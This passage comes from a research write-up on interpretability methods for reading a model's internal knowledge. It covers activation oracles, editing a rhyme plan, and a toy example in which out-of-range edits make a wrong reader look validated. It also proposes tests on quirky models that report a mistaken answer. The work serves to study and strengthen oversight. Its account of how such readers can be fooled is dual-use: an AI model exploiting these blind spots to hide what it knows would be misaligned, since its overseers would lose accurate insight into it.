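When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be only partly preserved in the reconstruction. If the plan is spread over several tokens, it is a small, real example of the non-local knowledge that the Alignment Research Center worries about.

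The rhyme wasn't planted and nobody can observe the plan directly, but the researchers could check the line that the model wrote. A person who read the first line might well guess "rabbit", so the description alone isn't evidence that the first model read the word from the activations. The edit is better evidence, though for a narrower claim. It shows that the difference between activations rebuilt from "mouse" and from "rabbit" affects the next line. That difference would be much the same if the description had been a lucky guess, so the result doesn't show how the first model arrived at "rabbit".

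*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes adding a very weak "pirate" signal to a model's activations. The oracle detected the signal, but a language model that read the output detected no change. An edit can therefore change a reader's answer even when it is too weak to visibly change behaviour. The signal may have changed the model's later computation too slightly to notice, or the oracle may simply respond to added signals. In the same set of experiments, the oracle missed real differences between complete and incomplete problems.

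Strong edits can also produce states that no real input would. If Δ is at right angles to h and α is 1, the edited vector is about 41% longer than the original. The specialised method that Karvonen and colleagues compared with their oracle gives its best results when the edit is strong enough to make the model nearly incoherent. When they replaced activations during training instead of adding to them, the activations at the dummy tokens grew to as much as 100,000 times their usual length, because nothing in the training kept them at a normal size.

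An edit outside the normal range can even appear to confirm a reader that is wrong. Suppose that a network has three variables:

- a records whether the diamond is there, and the forecast uses it;
- b is a copy of a that nothing later uses;
- c is 0 on every real input, but the forecast would use it if it changed.

The forecast is a + c, where 1 means a diamond and 0 means none. A reader that reports b + c is right on every real input. The smallest edit in Euclidean distance that changes the reader's answer from 1 to 0 lowers b and c by 0.5 each. This lowers the forecast to 0.5, and doubling the edit lowers it to 0. The forecast changes even though a is still 1, which makes it look as if the reader had found the variable that the network relies on. Interpretability researchers call this kind of result an illusion, because the edit acts through a route that the network never uses on real inputs.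 Keeping c at 0 shows this, because lowering b alone does not change the forecast.

A reader that reports a needs an edit of size 1, whereas one that reports b + c needs only √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, so the change-size penalty favours the wrong reader. If the reader reports b + 10c, the smallest edit is about 0.1 and hardly changes the forecast. Checking each variable against its normal range would catch a change in c but not a state where a is 1 and b is 0, which is just as impossible in practice, so developers would also have to check combinations of variables. If they also trained the predictor against the reader, that training could alter the states themselves, and the reader's earlier accuracy would no longer indicate its current accuracy.

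None of these experiments trained a reader with a change-size penalty or looked for the smallest edit that changes an answer. Quirky models would suit such a test because researchers know both the true answer and the one the model will give. They could find the smallest edit that reverses a reader's answer and the smallest edit along the same direction that reverses the model's answer. They could then compare the sizes of the two edits, both for readers known to track the truth and for readers known to track Bob. The pirate signal suggests that the two sizes can differ widely.
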